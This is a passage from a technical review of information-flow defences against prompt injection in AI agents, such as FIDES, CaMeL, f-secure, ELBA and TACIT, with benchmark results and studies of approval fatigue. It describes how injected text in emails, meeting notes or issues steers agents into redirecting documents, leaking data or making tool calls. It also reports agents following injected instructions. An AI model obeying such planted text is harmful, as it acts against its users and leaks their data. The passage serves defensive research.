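| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 82.0 | 75.0 |

With the checks in place, GPT-4o completed about 41% of tasks, down from about 82%, even though nobody was attacking it. These averages weight each suite by its number of tasks.

Switching to o1 helped in the workspace suite but not in banking or Slack. The planner assigns the label according to what the model has read, so a more capable model can help only by reading less or by finding a sequence of tool calls that the policy allows.

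Costa and colleagues inspected the failures of FIDES, which can hide untrusted text from its planner, and found mundane causes. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example by scheduling a transaction or updating the user's details. Reading the file taints the context, and the policy then blocks the action the file asks for. In one Slack task, the agent listed all the channels even though the user had already named the one to use. Channel names count as untrusted in that suite, so this unnecessary call tainted the context and the task failed. The basic planner can't hide anything, so it is at least as exposed to these problems.

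Travel escaped because of its policy. Its contexts fill up with untrusted text too, since strangers write hotel reviews. But many travel tasks need only tools that the policy allows in an untrusted context. The agent may send an email or create a calendar event there, as long as everyone who receives the data is allowed to read it and the message contains no untrusted link. No travel task broke those conditions. (The rise from 70% to 73% is probably noise, since the score without checks varied by about 5.5 points between runs.)

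A taint therefore has a downside only where a policy acts on it. In these experiments, money transfers, password changes and deletions require a trusted context, and relaxing that rule just to improve the score would be reckless.

The experiment may overstate the losses for two reasons. The labelling rule was so coarse that it marked even the manager's emails as untrusted, and the planner without checks was compared in runs without attackers. Under attack, that planner's score on the Slack suite fell from 93.3% to 67.6%. Labels still reduced performance greatly there, since the planner with checks scored only 9.5% under attack.

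### Dividing the work among several agents

If one conversation collects every label, one response is to split the work among several agents with separate contexts. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, using a simulation without a language model.

Each simulated task is a set of tool calls, some of which need the results of others. The simulator distributes the calls among the agents and marks some of them as sensitive. An agent that makes a sensitive call gets a high-sensitivity label, and so does any agent that receives the result or passes it along. Agents remember what they have seen, and nothing lowers a label. These are confidentiality labels, but "low" and "high" join just as T and U do.

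The *utility loss* is the share of affected calls:

loss = (calls that introduce the high label or run under it) ÷ (all calls)

If a single agent makes 20 calls in a task and one of them, at a random point, is sensitive, that call and every call after it count as affected. On average, that is 10.5 calls, or 52.5%. With four sensitive calls, the average is 84%.

More agents help because an agent that never receives the sensitive data keeps a clean label. Much also depends on which agents are directly linked, because messages between unlinked agents pass through others, which then pick up the label. Gregory and colleagues compared each network with an ideal one that had exactly the links a task required, and called the difference the *excess* loss. With five working agents and four sensitive calls out of 20, the excess was about 5 percentage points for a star, in which messages go through a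 central hub, and about 3 for a ring. It was practically zero when every agent was linked to every other.

Across nine networks, the rank correlation between utility loss and density (the share of possible links that exist) was −0.96. A correlation of −1 would mean that a denser network always had a lower loss. The sample is small, but the result makes sense because denser networks need fewer go-betweens.

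Increasing the number of agents from 5 to 20 reduced the loss further, but someone has to monitor the links, and a fully connected network has 10 links with 5 agents and 190 with 20. Giving the sensitive tools to the same few agents, for example by setting up a dedicated banking agent, also reduced the loss in every kind of network.

None of these measures removed the loss. It was substantial even in the ideal network, because some calls need sensitive results and the label has to follow the data. Gregory and colleagues conclude that good design alone can't prevent the loss, and that systems will also need safe ways to lower labels.

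Their measure is a proxy, as they acknowledge. It counts the calls that a policy might block, and a lenient policy could allow nearly all of them, as happened with AgentDojo's travel tasks. The simulated tasks are also random graphs, and they leave real workloads for future work. The simulation gives good reason to think that dense connections and grouped tools help, but it can't predict how many tasks a particular company's agents would fail.

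### Approval fatigue

When a check fails, the system can ask the user for approval instead of ending the task. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that this changes how the AgentDojo losses should be interpreted. The usual comparison is between an agent that must finish without any human approval and an unprotected agent that effectively has unlimited approval. Real products often fall in between. For example, GitHub Copilot's chat in Visual Studio Code reads without asking but needs the user's permission for other tool calls.

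Even heavily over-tainted labels save work compared with asking for approval before every consequential call, because the system asks only about calls that fail the check. On AgentDojo with the model o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential call needed 48.2 approvals for the tasks it completed, averaged over five runs. The basic planner with labels completed just as many tasks with 32.4 approvals. When nobody was available to approve calls, labels raised the share of tasks completed from 24.3% to 35.5%.

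Labels removed about a third of the interruptions. The rest can come in bursts, because a single taint affects every later call. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of a harmless email, labelled untrusted, containing a ten-item to-do list. Once the agent has read it, the user may have to approve ten separate actions.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls users' tendency to stop reading approval requests *approval fatigue*. Because of it, over-tainting could make a system less safe as well as less useful. If nearly every warning is needless, users learn to click through all of them, including the one about a real attack.

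The best measurement comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Partway through each coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

There are reasons to discount these figures somewhat. Anthropic was making the case for its own automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were working in a test environment and had little to lose. Some of the decline might also have occurred because hasty testers get through more prompts than careful ones, and so make up more of the group still answering after 50 prompts. The prompts were ordinary requests to run commands, without any information about untrusted sources.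 But even if the refusal rate were twice the measured 13.6%, testers would still have approved most of the commands.

These results cast doubt on the assumption in Kolluri and colleagues' comparison that a human reviewer would stop any call that came from an injection. If reviewers refused only 13.6% of those calls, about 86% of the attacks that the labels had caught would still go through.

Some users deal with the prompts by turning them off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. An administrator could do something similar with taint labels by marking the whole mailbox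 as trusted, which would unblock both the stalled tasks and the attacks.

Evidence from software teams points the same way, though less directly. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared reviewers' early and late decisions on code changes submitted by AI agents. Approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while reviewers put less effort into comments. Approval of human-written changes fell over the same period, and the AI changes didn't get smaller, so easier work doesn't seem to explain the rise. Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload fits the whole pattern better than reviewers learning which agents deserve trust, though such learning may have played a part.

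An experiment with 113 people from outside the software industry gives some reason to doubt that fewer warnings would make people careful again. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), each participant supervised an agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved every action individually. Another group first wrote standing rules, such as "never delete" or "ask before spending", which cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9.

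The group with fewer prompts blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach. Most of its rules were set to "ask", so participants had to decide on most of the unwanted actions, and they approved them. Participants personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group.

Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so Yan's result doesn't contradict the decline after 50. It also fits the Anthropic experiment's finding that testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session, before fatigue made their reviewing worse. Reducing needless taint warnings would probably help people notice the real ones, but if they behaved like those testers, a design that depends on them noticing would still let most attacks through.

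## Keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans

If the stranger's email never enters the planner's context, the context label stays T and the planner can still send mail and pay bills. But something has to read the email to summarise it.

### The dual-model pattern

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the work between two models. A *privileged* model, the planner, receives the user's request and can call tools. A *quarantined* model reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, sits between them. It runs the tools, stores the results, and gives the planner only a name for each result, such as `$email-summary-1`. The planner can use that name in a later tool call, and the controller substitutes the text when it runs the call.

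The running example would go like this:

| Step | The planner's request | What the controller stores | Label of the stored text | Context label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the five emails | The emails, as `$emails-1` | U | T |
| 2 | Have the quarantined model summarise `$emails-1` | The summary, as `$email-summary-1` | U | T |
| 3 | Send `$email-summary-1` to the manager | Nothing | none | T |

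The stranger's instruction to forward the top email reaches only the quarantined model, which can't send anything. The planner chose the tool and the recipient from the user's request alone, so both carry the label T (trusted), and only the message body carries U (untrusted).

The policy has to change too. A rule that requires every argument of a consequential call to be trusted would still block step 3, because the message body depends on untrusted text. Costa and colleagues suggest requiring only the call and the recipient to be trusted. This rule wouldn't help the basic planner, which gives every argument the same label.

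The attacker can still spoil the summary, for example by getting the quarantined model to return an empty one. The pattern also does not address confidentiality, so the reader set attached to the stranger's email would still block sending the summary to the manager. To allow that, the planner would have to leave the email out, perhaps by selecting emails by sender, or someone would have to deliberately widen the reader set.

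Willison (2025) describes a simpler design in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, which fixes the whole list of tool calls before any tool runs. If the user asks the agent to send today's schedule to their boss, the planner lists two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the boss. A malicious calendar entry could corrupt the body of that email but couldn't change who receives it.

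Willison called the dual-model proposal "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build, and a single bug that passes untrusted text to the planner undoes the protection. An attacker can also manipulate the user through the quarantined model's output. For example, a summary might include a block of encoded private data and a request that the user paste it into a website in return for a funny picture.

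### A sound plan with a corrupted argument

There is a more basic flaw, which researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out in 2025. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with their example. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and adds that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and say which document he wanted. The planner can write a sensible plan without reading the notes:

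1. Find the notes.
2. Have the quarantined model extract the document's name and Bob's address.
3. Fetch the document.
4. Send it to the address.

Suppose an attacker has added a line to the notes telling any AI that reads them to give a different address for Bob. The quarantined model returns the attacker's address. The planner receives only a name for the result, such as `$address-1`, and sends the document to the attacker. The steps are the ones the user wanted, in the right order, but the attacker has chosen one of the arguments, the address. The quarantined model also extracts the document's name, so the attacker could choose a more valuable document as well.

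The summary to the manager didn't have this problem because the user had named the recipient. The manager's address is labelled T, while Bob's address comes from the notes and is labelled U. Willison's original pattern doesn't check for this difference.

### How CaMeL tracks each value

CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning") is the DeepMind researchers' answer. Its planner writes the plan as a program in a restricted version of Python, a language that models already write well. For Bob's document, the program might look like this:

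```
notes = find_notes("last meeting")
doc_name = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's address?", notes)
document = fetch(doc_name)
send_email(to=address, body="As promised", attachment=document)
```

The planner writes all of this before any tool runs, so its context contains nothing from the notes. A custom interpreter then parses the program into a tree of operations and evaluates them one by one, recording which values went into each result. Every value carries *capabilities*, which in CaMeL are tags for where the value came from and who may read it. These tags serve as integrity and confidentiality labels.

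| Value | Derived from | Integrity label |
|---|---|---|
| `notes` | The notes file | U |
| `doc_name` | `notes` | U |
| `address` | `notes` | U |
| `document` | `doc_name` and the user's files | U |
| "As promised" | The program itself | T |

CaMeL can label each value separately because its plan is ordinary code, which shows which values feed into which. The exception is the quarantined model, which is still opaque, so its answers inherit the labels of everything it read.

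Before each tool call, the interpreter checks that tool's policy. In Willison's simplified version of the rules, the assistant may always read mail but may send it only to a trusted recipient. Here the recipient's address comes from the notes, so the interpreter asks the user to approve the email unless the address is already trusted under the user's policies.

The interpreter can't distinguish Bob's address from one the attacker supplied, so it prompts the user to confirm the address in both cases. A list of trusted contacts removes this step for people the user knows. However, an attacker could then redirect the document to someone else on the list, and only a check on who may read the document would prevent that.

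The design also improves privacy, because the company that hosts the planner receives the user's request but none of the tool results. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so a smaller quarantined model could do it on the user's computer.

### What CaMeL costs its users

Somebody has to write and maintain the policies. DeepMind's CaMeL paper lists this among the system's limitations, along with the risk that users will tire of approving actions. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, is nervous about any design that makes end users think about security policies.

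Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, point out that every tool has its own policy function, so an organisation with hundreds of tools may end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. They also estimate, from GPT-4's response times, that a quarantined model could take more than ten seconds to read ten emails separately. Current models may be faster.

Tallam and Miller suggest saving time by putting many texts into one call, for example to extract the amounts from 100 receipts at once. But one malicious receipt could then change the amounts that the model reports for the other 99, so every amount would need the join of all 100 labels.

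Approvals are also a weak point, since Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. An email address is probably easier to check than a shell command, but the user still has to notice that the address isn't Bob's.

### Tasks that a planner can do without reading the data

Hiding text from the planner has no cost for some tasks and makes others impossible. Costa and colleagues call a task *data-independent* if one fixed sequence of tool calls, with one fixed final reply, solves it whatever the data turn out to be. Let D be the set of possible states of the data, and let S(d) be the set of action sequences that solve the task in state d. The task is data-independent if some sequence belongs to every S(d):

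⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D

Otherwise it is *data-dependent*.

Forwarding the top three emails to a colleague is data-independent because the same two calls work for any three emails. The planner makes one call to read the emails, which returns a name such as `#read_emails_0`, and a second call to send whatever that name stands for. Summarising the emails first is also data-independent, though it needs a quarantined model to write the summary.

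Now suppose the user wants a calendar event only if one of the three emails asks for a meeting. In a mailbox with such a request, every correct sequence creates an event. In a mailbox without one, no correct sequence does. A planner that gets back only names receives the same names from both mailboxes, so it acts the same way and fails in one of them. Asking the quarantined model whether there is a request doesn't help, because the answer also comes back as a name. (A system could show the planner a bare yes or no, but that means deliberately accepting a little untrusted influence.)

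A planner that writes programs can make its plan depend on untrusted text without reading it. It writes "if the quarantined model answers yes, create the event", and the interpreter checks the answer. Whoever wrote the untrusted text can then determine whether the event is created, which is roughly what the user asked for. But the planner has to write every branch in advance. It can't do that if the user says "complete the tasks due today in my to-do app", because the instructions are in the data.

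Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's 97 user tasks by hand. The table gives the percentage of each suite.

| Suite | Data-independent, no quarantined model needed | Data-independent with a quarantined model | Data-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 47.5 | 47.5 | 5.0 |
| Travel | 0.0 | 90.0 | 10.0 |
| Banking | 18.7 | 37.5 | 43.8 |
| Slack | 19.0 | 38.1 | 42.9 |

The three groups contain 26, 51 and 20 tasks respectively, so about four in five tasks don't require the planner to read untrusted data. The exceptions are mostly in banking and Slack, where labels had reduced the basic planner's performance the most.

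Costa and colleagues also tested a planner that had no quarantined model and could pass untrusted text along by name but never read it. With GPT-4o and the policy checks on, it completed about 46% of tasks, compared with 41% for the basic planner. In principle it should have completed only the 26 tasks in the first column, or 27%. The rest came from lucky guesses, lenient scoring and tasks in which the right response was to do nothing. No attack succeeded against this planner, even with the checks off.

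### Showing the planner only trusted results

If the data that decide the next step come from a trusted source, the planner can safely read them. *f*-secure, which Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao (2024) present in *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, works this way. Its planner writes one step at a time, in a fixed format that names a tool and its inputs. An executor runs the step, and a security monitor then decides, item by item, which results the planner may read. Trusted items go into the planner's context as text, and untrusted ones stay behind references. (FIDES also hides results selectively.)

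In one of Wu et al.'s cases, a user asks the agent to read emails about company budgets and notify the manager if any budget exceeds $1,000. The search finds two emails from colleagues, with budgets of $724 and $1,024, and one from an attacker who wants all the budgets. The planner reads the two colleagues' emails and notifies the manager. *f*-secure completes this data-dependent task without showing the planner the attack.

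The case would fail if the deciding email came from outside the organization. The monitor would hide an honest contractor's $5,000 budget just as it hid the attack, and the manager would not be told. The case also relies on trusting mail from colleagues, which is risky.

Wu and colleagues prove a property that they call *execution trace non-compromise*. Let q be the user's request, π a sequence of steps, and Q₁ and Q₂ two collections of information that contain the same trusted items. Then

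Pr[π | q, Q₁] = Pr[π | q, Q₂]

Untrusted information therefore has no effect on how likely the planner is to choose any sequence of steps. This is noninterference for the plan. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover the data the plan handles. A step can refer to Bob's address without containing it, so the same sequence of steps could send the document to Bob or to an attacker without violating the theorem.

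Costa and colleagues object that the working version of *f*-secure lets implicit flows taint the plan. This may happen through retries, because when a step fails, the monitor calls the planner for a new one, and untrusted data may have caused the failure.

In tests on four models from 2023 and 2024, between 1% and 67% of attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, depending on the model and the style of attack, and none succeeded against *f*-secure. Wu and colleagues labelled every tool output in these tests as untrusted, so the planner never read an attack. The result shows that the monitor works when the labels are right.

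### Letting the quarantined side use tools

A quarantined model can be too restricted to finish its job. If an email says that the project's new deadline is in a shared document, the model can't open the document, and the planner has no information about it. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) therefore lets the side that reads untrusted text call tools, and relies on labels to prevent misuse.

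In the ELBA system, the agent acts by writing programs in Haskell, where a program's type specifies what effects it may have, such as writing to a file. ELBA checks the types before it runs a program. A program can start sub-agents, which write their own programs under the same or stricter rules. ELBA tracks taint with LIO, an existing Haskell library that keeps a context label for each computation and checks it when the program calls a tool.

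Suppose the main agent uses a sub-agent to read the stranger's email and draft a message. It starts the sub-agent inside a function called `toLabeled`. The sub-agent's context label begins at T and becomes U when it reads the email. From then on, tools that require a trusted context reject its calls, but it can still use other tools, so it could open the shared document. The sub-agent returns its draft as a sealed value labelled U. The main agent's label stays T as long as it doesn't open the draft, and it can pass the sealed draft to a messaging tool along with a recipient it chose itself.

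Zhou and colleagues compared ELBA with CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks, using four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.4. With policies on and no attacks, ELBA completed 8 to 10 tasks, depending on the model, and CaMeL completed 4 to 6. With policies off, ELBA completed 14 to 18 and CaMeL completed 13 to 17. ELBA's advantage with policies on is plausible, because its agents can look at data and then write more code, while CaMeL's planner has to write all its code in advance. But the advantage is only three to five tasks per model. ELBA also took about three times as long to run, mainly because it makes more calls to the model.

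The benchmark's ordinary attacks all failed against both systems, even with policies off, so they couldn't distinguish the two. Zhou and colleagues simulated a worse case for ELBA. Whenever a sub-agent was about to read text containing an attack, they replaced its whole prompt with that text, so that the attacker's words became its instructions. With policies off, between 16% and 42% of these attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With policies on, all 735 attempts failed for every model.

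This test is more informative than most in this field that report no successful attacks, because the attacks did take over the sub-agents and the labels still contained them. The policies also blocked a lot of legitimate work. The share of tasks completed under these attacks fell from 67–76% to 40–48%.

### Checking the code before it runs

CaMeL and LIO detect a forbidden flow when the program reaches it. By then, earlier steps may already have sent messages or changed files. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, which checks for forbidden flows before any code runs. The agent writes its code in Scala, and the compiler rejects unsafe code.

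In TACIT, a *capability* is a value in the program that grants access to something, such as a file or the network, whereas CaMeL uses the word for its tags. Each function's type lists the capabilities the function can use. TACIT puts secret text in a wrapper called `Classified`, and only functions that use no capabilities may work on the contents. For example, a function that counts the words in a secret contract compiles, but one that writes the contract to an ordinary file doesn't, because it needs a capability to access the file.

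In Willison's pattern, the planner is trusted and the quarantined model may be under an attacker's control. TACIT instead treats the planner, a cloud model, as a possible attacker and gives secrets to a trusted model that can run locally. That model can summarise a secret contract, but the summary stays in the wrapper. When the agent prints the summary, the user sees the text and the agent gets back a row of asterisks. If the user later asks how long the summary is, the agent can write code to measure it without reading it.

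This mainly protects confidentiality. Untrusted text outside the wrapper goes to the agent and may steer it, but TACIT limits the agent to actions its capabilities allow. In the running example, an agent with permission to email anyone could obey the stranger if the mailbox weren't classified.

Odersky and colleagues ran 131 trials with each of two models on a software project that contained secret files. The trials included hidden injections and direct requests for the secrets. No secret reached the agent's output when the wrapper was on. Without it, MiniMax M2.5 revealed secrets in 8 of the 11 trials in which the user's own prompt was malicious.

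In 1,926 trials on AgentDojo, one attack against TACIT was scored as successful. In that trial, the agent booked the right hotel and then quoted a review that praised another one.

TACIT's completion rates on AgentDojo differ widely from CaMeL's on some tasks and models, though Odersky and colleagues describe them as comparable. With the model o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 53% of workspace tasks and CaMeL 81%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT completed 64% of travel tasks and CaMeL 1%.

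CaMeL's developers reported the figures used for it in this comparison, 49% and 69% on Slack with those two models. Zhou and colleagues measured 19% to 29% with policies on and 62% to 81% with them off. The two evaluations used different models, but CaMeL's score seems to depend at least as much on the policies as on the design, and we can't tell from these results which system gets more work done.

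Checking code in advance adds little delay. The compiler takes under a second for a typical piece of code, and in a separate test on customer-service tasks, at most 8% of the agents' programs needed another attempt. But the compiler can't check other programs that the agent starts. If the agent may run a general command for printing files, it might read a secret file and get the text without the wrapper. Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only a few specific commands, and also running the agent in a sandbox when security is critical.

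## FIDES: hiding only what would change the label

Willison's dual-model pattern and CaMeL hide every tool result from the planner, even results that no outsider could have altered, so the planner loses useful information. If a user asks for a summary of this week's project emails, for example, the planner needs the dates, and it can safely read timestamps generated by the mail system.

FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System), a planner that Costa and colleagues designed at Microsoft, hides part of a tool result only if reading it would make the context label more restrictive. *f*-secure also shows its planner the trusted items and hides the rest, but FIDES can hide individual fields within an item. Its planner can also read hidden text, which then taints the context.

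### Hiding and restoring fields

Tools usually return structured data, such as a list of emails, each with a date, a sender and a body. A label on any part of this structure covers everything inside that part, except fields that have their own labels.

When a result arrives, a function called HIDE works through it from the top. Let ℓ be the label of the current part and c the context label.

1. If ℓ ⋢ c, reading this part would make the context label more restrictive. HIDE stores the part in the planner's memory, together with its label, and leaves a variable name in its place.
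2. If ℓ ⊑ c, the part stays visible. If it contains smaller parts, HIDE repeats the test on each of them.

The context label already covers the label of everything left visible, so the context label doesn't change. If the context is already untrusted, HIDE leaves untrusted text visible, because hiding it would no longer protect anything.

A function called EXPAND reverses the substitution. When the planner requests a tool call with a variable in an argument, EXPAND replaces the variable's name with the stored text and gives that argument the stored label. The text goes to the tool, not the planner.

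As a result, the parts of a call can have different labels. The basic planner would label the whole request U, but FIDES can label the call and the recipient T and only the body U.

Here is how FIDES would handle the stranger's email from the running example, with a trusted date and an untrusted body.

| Step | What happens | What the planner sees | Context label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user asks for a summary to go to the manager | The request | T |
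| 2 | The mail tool returns the date (T) and the body (U) | Nothing yet | T |
| 3 | HIDE finds T ⊑ T for the date and U ⋢ T for the body | `date: 3 March, body: #email_0.body#` | T |
| 4 | The quarantined model summarises `#email_0.body#`, and the summary gets the label T ⊔ U = U | `#summary_0#` | T |
| 5 | The planner requests an email to the manager with `#summary_0#` as its body | Only the variable name | T |
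| 6 | EXPAND inserts the summary, and the policy check examines a call labelled T with a recipient labelled T and a body labelled U | Nothing new | T |

The trace compares only integrity labels, as Costa and colleagues did in their tests. The full algorithm also compares confidentiality labels, so it could hide the date of a private email.

The date stays visible only because someone gave it its own label. If the mail tool put a single U on the whole email, HIDE would replace the email with one variable name. *Causality Laundering* (2026) notes more generally that if every field inherits its parent's label, the system is back to labelling whole objects. Labelling fields separately takes work for every tool, and the labels that Microsoft and GitHub have added to GitHub's tool server still cover whole results.

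HIDE also leaves the shape of a result visible, which can be useful. In one AgentDojo task, the user wants Alice added to the Slack channel with the fewest messages. Channel names and messages are both untrusted, so the planner received only variable names in their place. It read the channels, found one that returned an empty list, and added Alice to `#get_channels-result-0-3#` without access to the channel's name.

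However, anyone who can post in those channels can change the counts and so influence which channel Alice joins, and the labels don't record that influence.

### Opening a variable

Sometimes the planner can't choose its next step without reading the hidden text. It can then call a tool that expands a variable into its context, which raises the context label to U for the rest of the run. From that point on, FIDES works much like the basic planner. (Costa and colleagues also describe a middle option, in which the quarantined model may answer only in a restricted format such as yes or no, but they left it out of their tests.)

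In FIDES, the model decides when to read hidden content, whereas CaMeL's planner can't, because it writes its program before any tool runs. A bad decision can only keep the user's task from being completed, because the policy check still applies to every call, whatever the model has read.

### What each policy stops

FIDES enforces the same two policies as the basic planner. Consequential actions need a trusted origin, and data may go only to people allowed to read it.

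Requiring a trusted origin stops the stranger from steering the agent, but it doesn't restrict who receives the data. Suppose Alex's agent treats mail from colleagues as trusted. After it reads Priya's sales figures and Marco's question, its context is still labeled T, so this policy would let it send the figures to Marco. The policy on readers would block that email, but it wouldn't stop the agent from following an injected order to delete the mailbox.

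For AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues combined the two policies into three rules and assigned one to each tool that needed checking.

| Context label | May all recipients read the data? | Either condition is enough (sending mail and messages, creating calendar events) | Trusted context required (payments, passwords, bookings, deletions) | Both conditions required (adding people to a calendar event) |
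|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | Yes | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| T | No | Allow | Allow | Block |
| U | Yes | Allow | Block | Block |
| U | No | Block | Block | Block |

A message with an untrusted link counts as failing the test on recipients, because opening the link can send data to whoever runs the website.

The "either" rule lets the assistant send the summary to the manager, even though the manager isn't one of the summary's permitted readers. The planner requested the email in a trusted context, which counts under the rule as evidence that the user meant to share the information. This is a form of *robust declassification*, in which a system may disclose data to new readers only if no untrusted source influenced the decision.

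The same rule blocks an attack that researchers demonstrated on coding assistants. In Microsoft's version, a stranger opens an issue in a public code repository and asks for information from a private one. Once an assistant has read both the issue and the private repository, its context is untrusted and contains data that the public may not read, so it can't post a reply. An assistant working only in public repositories, or only in private ones, can carry on without asking anyone.

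### Attacks on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues paired each user task with every injection task in the same suite. They used AgentDojo's *Tool Knowledge* attack, in which the attacker knows the agent's tools and plants instructions to call them in a particular sequence. They kept the coarse labels from the basic planner's tests. The table shows how many injections succeeded with GPT-4o after the researchers removed the cases that AgentDojo misjudged.

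| Planner | Checks off | Checks on |
|---|---|---|
| Basic planner | 152 | 0 |
| Planner that passes variables but can't open them | 0 | 0 |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 |

With the checks off, FIDES could open a variable and then follow an injected instruction it found there. Hiding text prevented most of the injections, and the checks were needed to stop the remaining 21. For comparison, 20 injections succeeded against a defence without labels, in which the model picks the tools it expects to need before it starts and loses access to the others.

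The zeros apply to fewer cases than they seem to, partly because the labels came from the benchmark's own attacks. Also, wherever a rule required a trusted context, Costa and colleagues checked the label of the call and ignored the labels of its arguments. They point out that a policy could also require a trusted recipient, but they didn't test such a policy.

In the earlier example, a user wants to send Bob a document and says that his address is in the meeting notes. FIDES would ask the quarantined model for the address and get back `#address_0#`. The planner, still in a trusted context, would then request an email to `#address_0#`. EXPAND would correctly label the recipient U, but the tested rule would allow the email anyway. An attacker who had replaced Bob's address in the notes with their own would receive the document. The *Tool Knowledge* attack tries to get the agent to make tool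 calls that the attacker chose, so it isn't designed to exploit this weakness.

### How many tasks FIDES completed

With the checks on and no attacks, FIDES completed the following percentages of user tasks. The last column adds up the tasks that Costa and colleagues classify as solvable without the planner itself reading untrusted text.

| Suite | FIDES with GPT-4o | FIDES with o1 | Solvable without reading untrusted text |
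|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 59.0 | 64.5 | 95.0 |
| Travel | 41.0 | 68.0 | 90.0 |
| Banking | 52.5 | 56.2 | 56.2 |
| Slack | 47.6 | 54.3 | 57.1 |

Under the same checks, FIDES beat the basic planner by an average of 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with o1, counting each suite equally. With o1, it came close to the last column in banking and Slack but fell well short of it in the workspace suite.

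On the travel tasks, by contrast, GPT-4o completed 73% with the basic planner and only 41% with FIDES. Most of these tasks need only tools that the policy allows in an untrusted context, so hiding the hotel reviews didn't help and made the planner handle everything by variable name. With o1, a stronger model, the gap shrank to 7 points.

Costa and colleagues also switched the checks off to measure how much this extra complexity reduces task completion. FIDES's completion rate was then 6.3 points lower than the basic planner's with o1, and 23.7 points lower with GPT-4o, the weaker model. Their introduction emphasises the o1 figure.

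Attacks had little effect on FIDES's ability to finish the user's tasks. With the checks on, its score under attack changed by less than six points in every suite and rose in two.

FIDES is also more expensive to run, because each question to the quarantined model is another model call. Kolluri and colleagues estimated that, with GPT-4o, FIDES cost 1.6 to 4.3 times as much per task as the basic planner with labels, depending on the suite, though the average task still cost less than four US cents.

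### Why it failed

Costa and colleagues inspected the tasks that FIDES failed with GPT-4o and found that most failures were intended. The typical case was a banking task that asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file. A more capable model can't solve this problem, because somebody has to decide that the file deserves to be trusted.

The other failures were mistakes by the model. It tainted its context with needless reads, such as listing the Slack channels. It mixed up variable names, which led it to take wrong actions or get stuck. It also used the quarantined model inconsistently, although other runs showed that it could use it. Some of this may be due to the prompt, which Costa and colleagues tuned on workspace tasks with GPT-4o and then reused for all the other suites and for o1.

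The agent changed a bank password because of one large payment. This case is harder to classify because the benchmark counted it as a success. HIDE had put the payment's description in a variable. The planner could have opened the variable, but the policy would then have blocked the password change.

So the agent made a security decision without looking at the most informative evidence, and the user had no reason to expect that. Such successes also inflate the scores a little. FIDES's 56.2% in banking matches the share of tasks solvable without reading untrusted text, but some of the tasks it completed may have been lucky guesses on tasks that do require reading it.

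I also question the label on the amount, which counted as trusted because the rule distrusts only the fields that AgentDojo's attacks target. In a real bank account, whoever sends or charges the money chooses the amount. A number can't carry an injected instruction, but a stranger who knew how the agent behaved could trigger a password change by making a large transaction.

### Results with newer models

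GPT-4o and o1 both date from 2024. In February 2026, Kolluri and colleagues published a rerun of FIDES on AgentDojo under the same policies, with models up to GPT-5 at high reasoning effort. They also tested Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner knows the policies. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each planner completed without human approval.

| Model | Basic planner with labels | FIDES | Prudentia |
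|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 50.3 | 42.5 |
| o3-mini | 35.5 | 50.1 | 59.1 |
| o4-mini | 42.5 | 53.2 | 59.4 |
| GPT-5 | 43.4 | 57.1 | 72.7 |

FIDES beat the basic planner by between 11 and 15 points with every model. FIDES gained only about 7 points when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, even though GPT-5 is a much better model.

GPT-5 handled the variables without trouble. If a human approved every call that failed a check, FIDES completed 78.9% of tasks with GPT-5, compared with 72.3% for the basic planner. With GPT-4o, FIDES trailed the basic planner by 16 percentage points on the same measure. Hiding text therefore does not lower the score when the model is good enough.

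The policy still limited FIDES. The difference between 78.9% and 57.1% is made up of tasks that GPT-5 could do only with calls that failed a check. Prudentia's score suggests that many of those violations were avoidable. Its tool descriptions state which policy applies to each tool, and its planner tracks its own context label. Before opening a variable, the planner is supposed to explain why and list the calls it plans to make afterwards.

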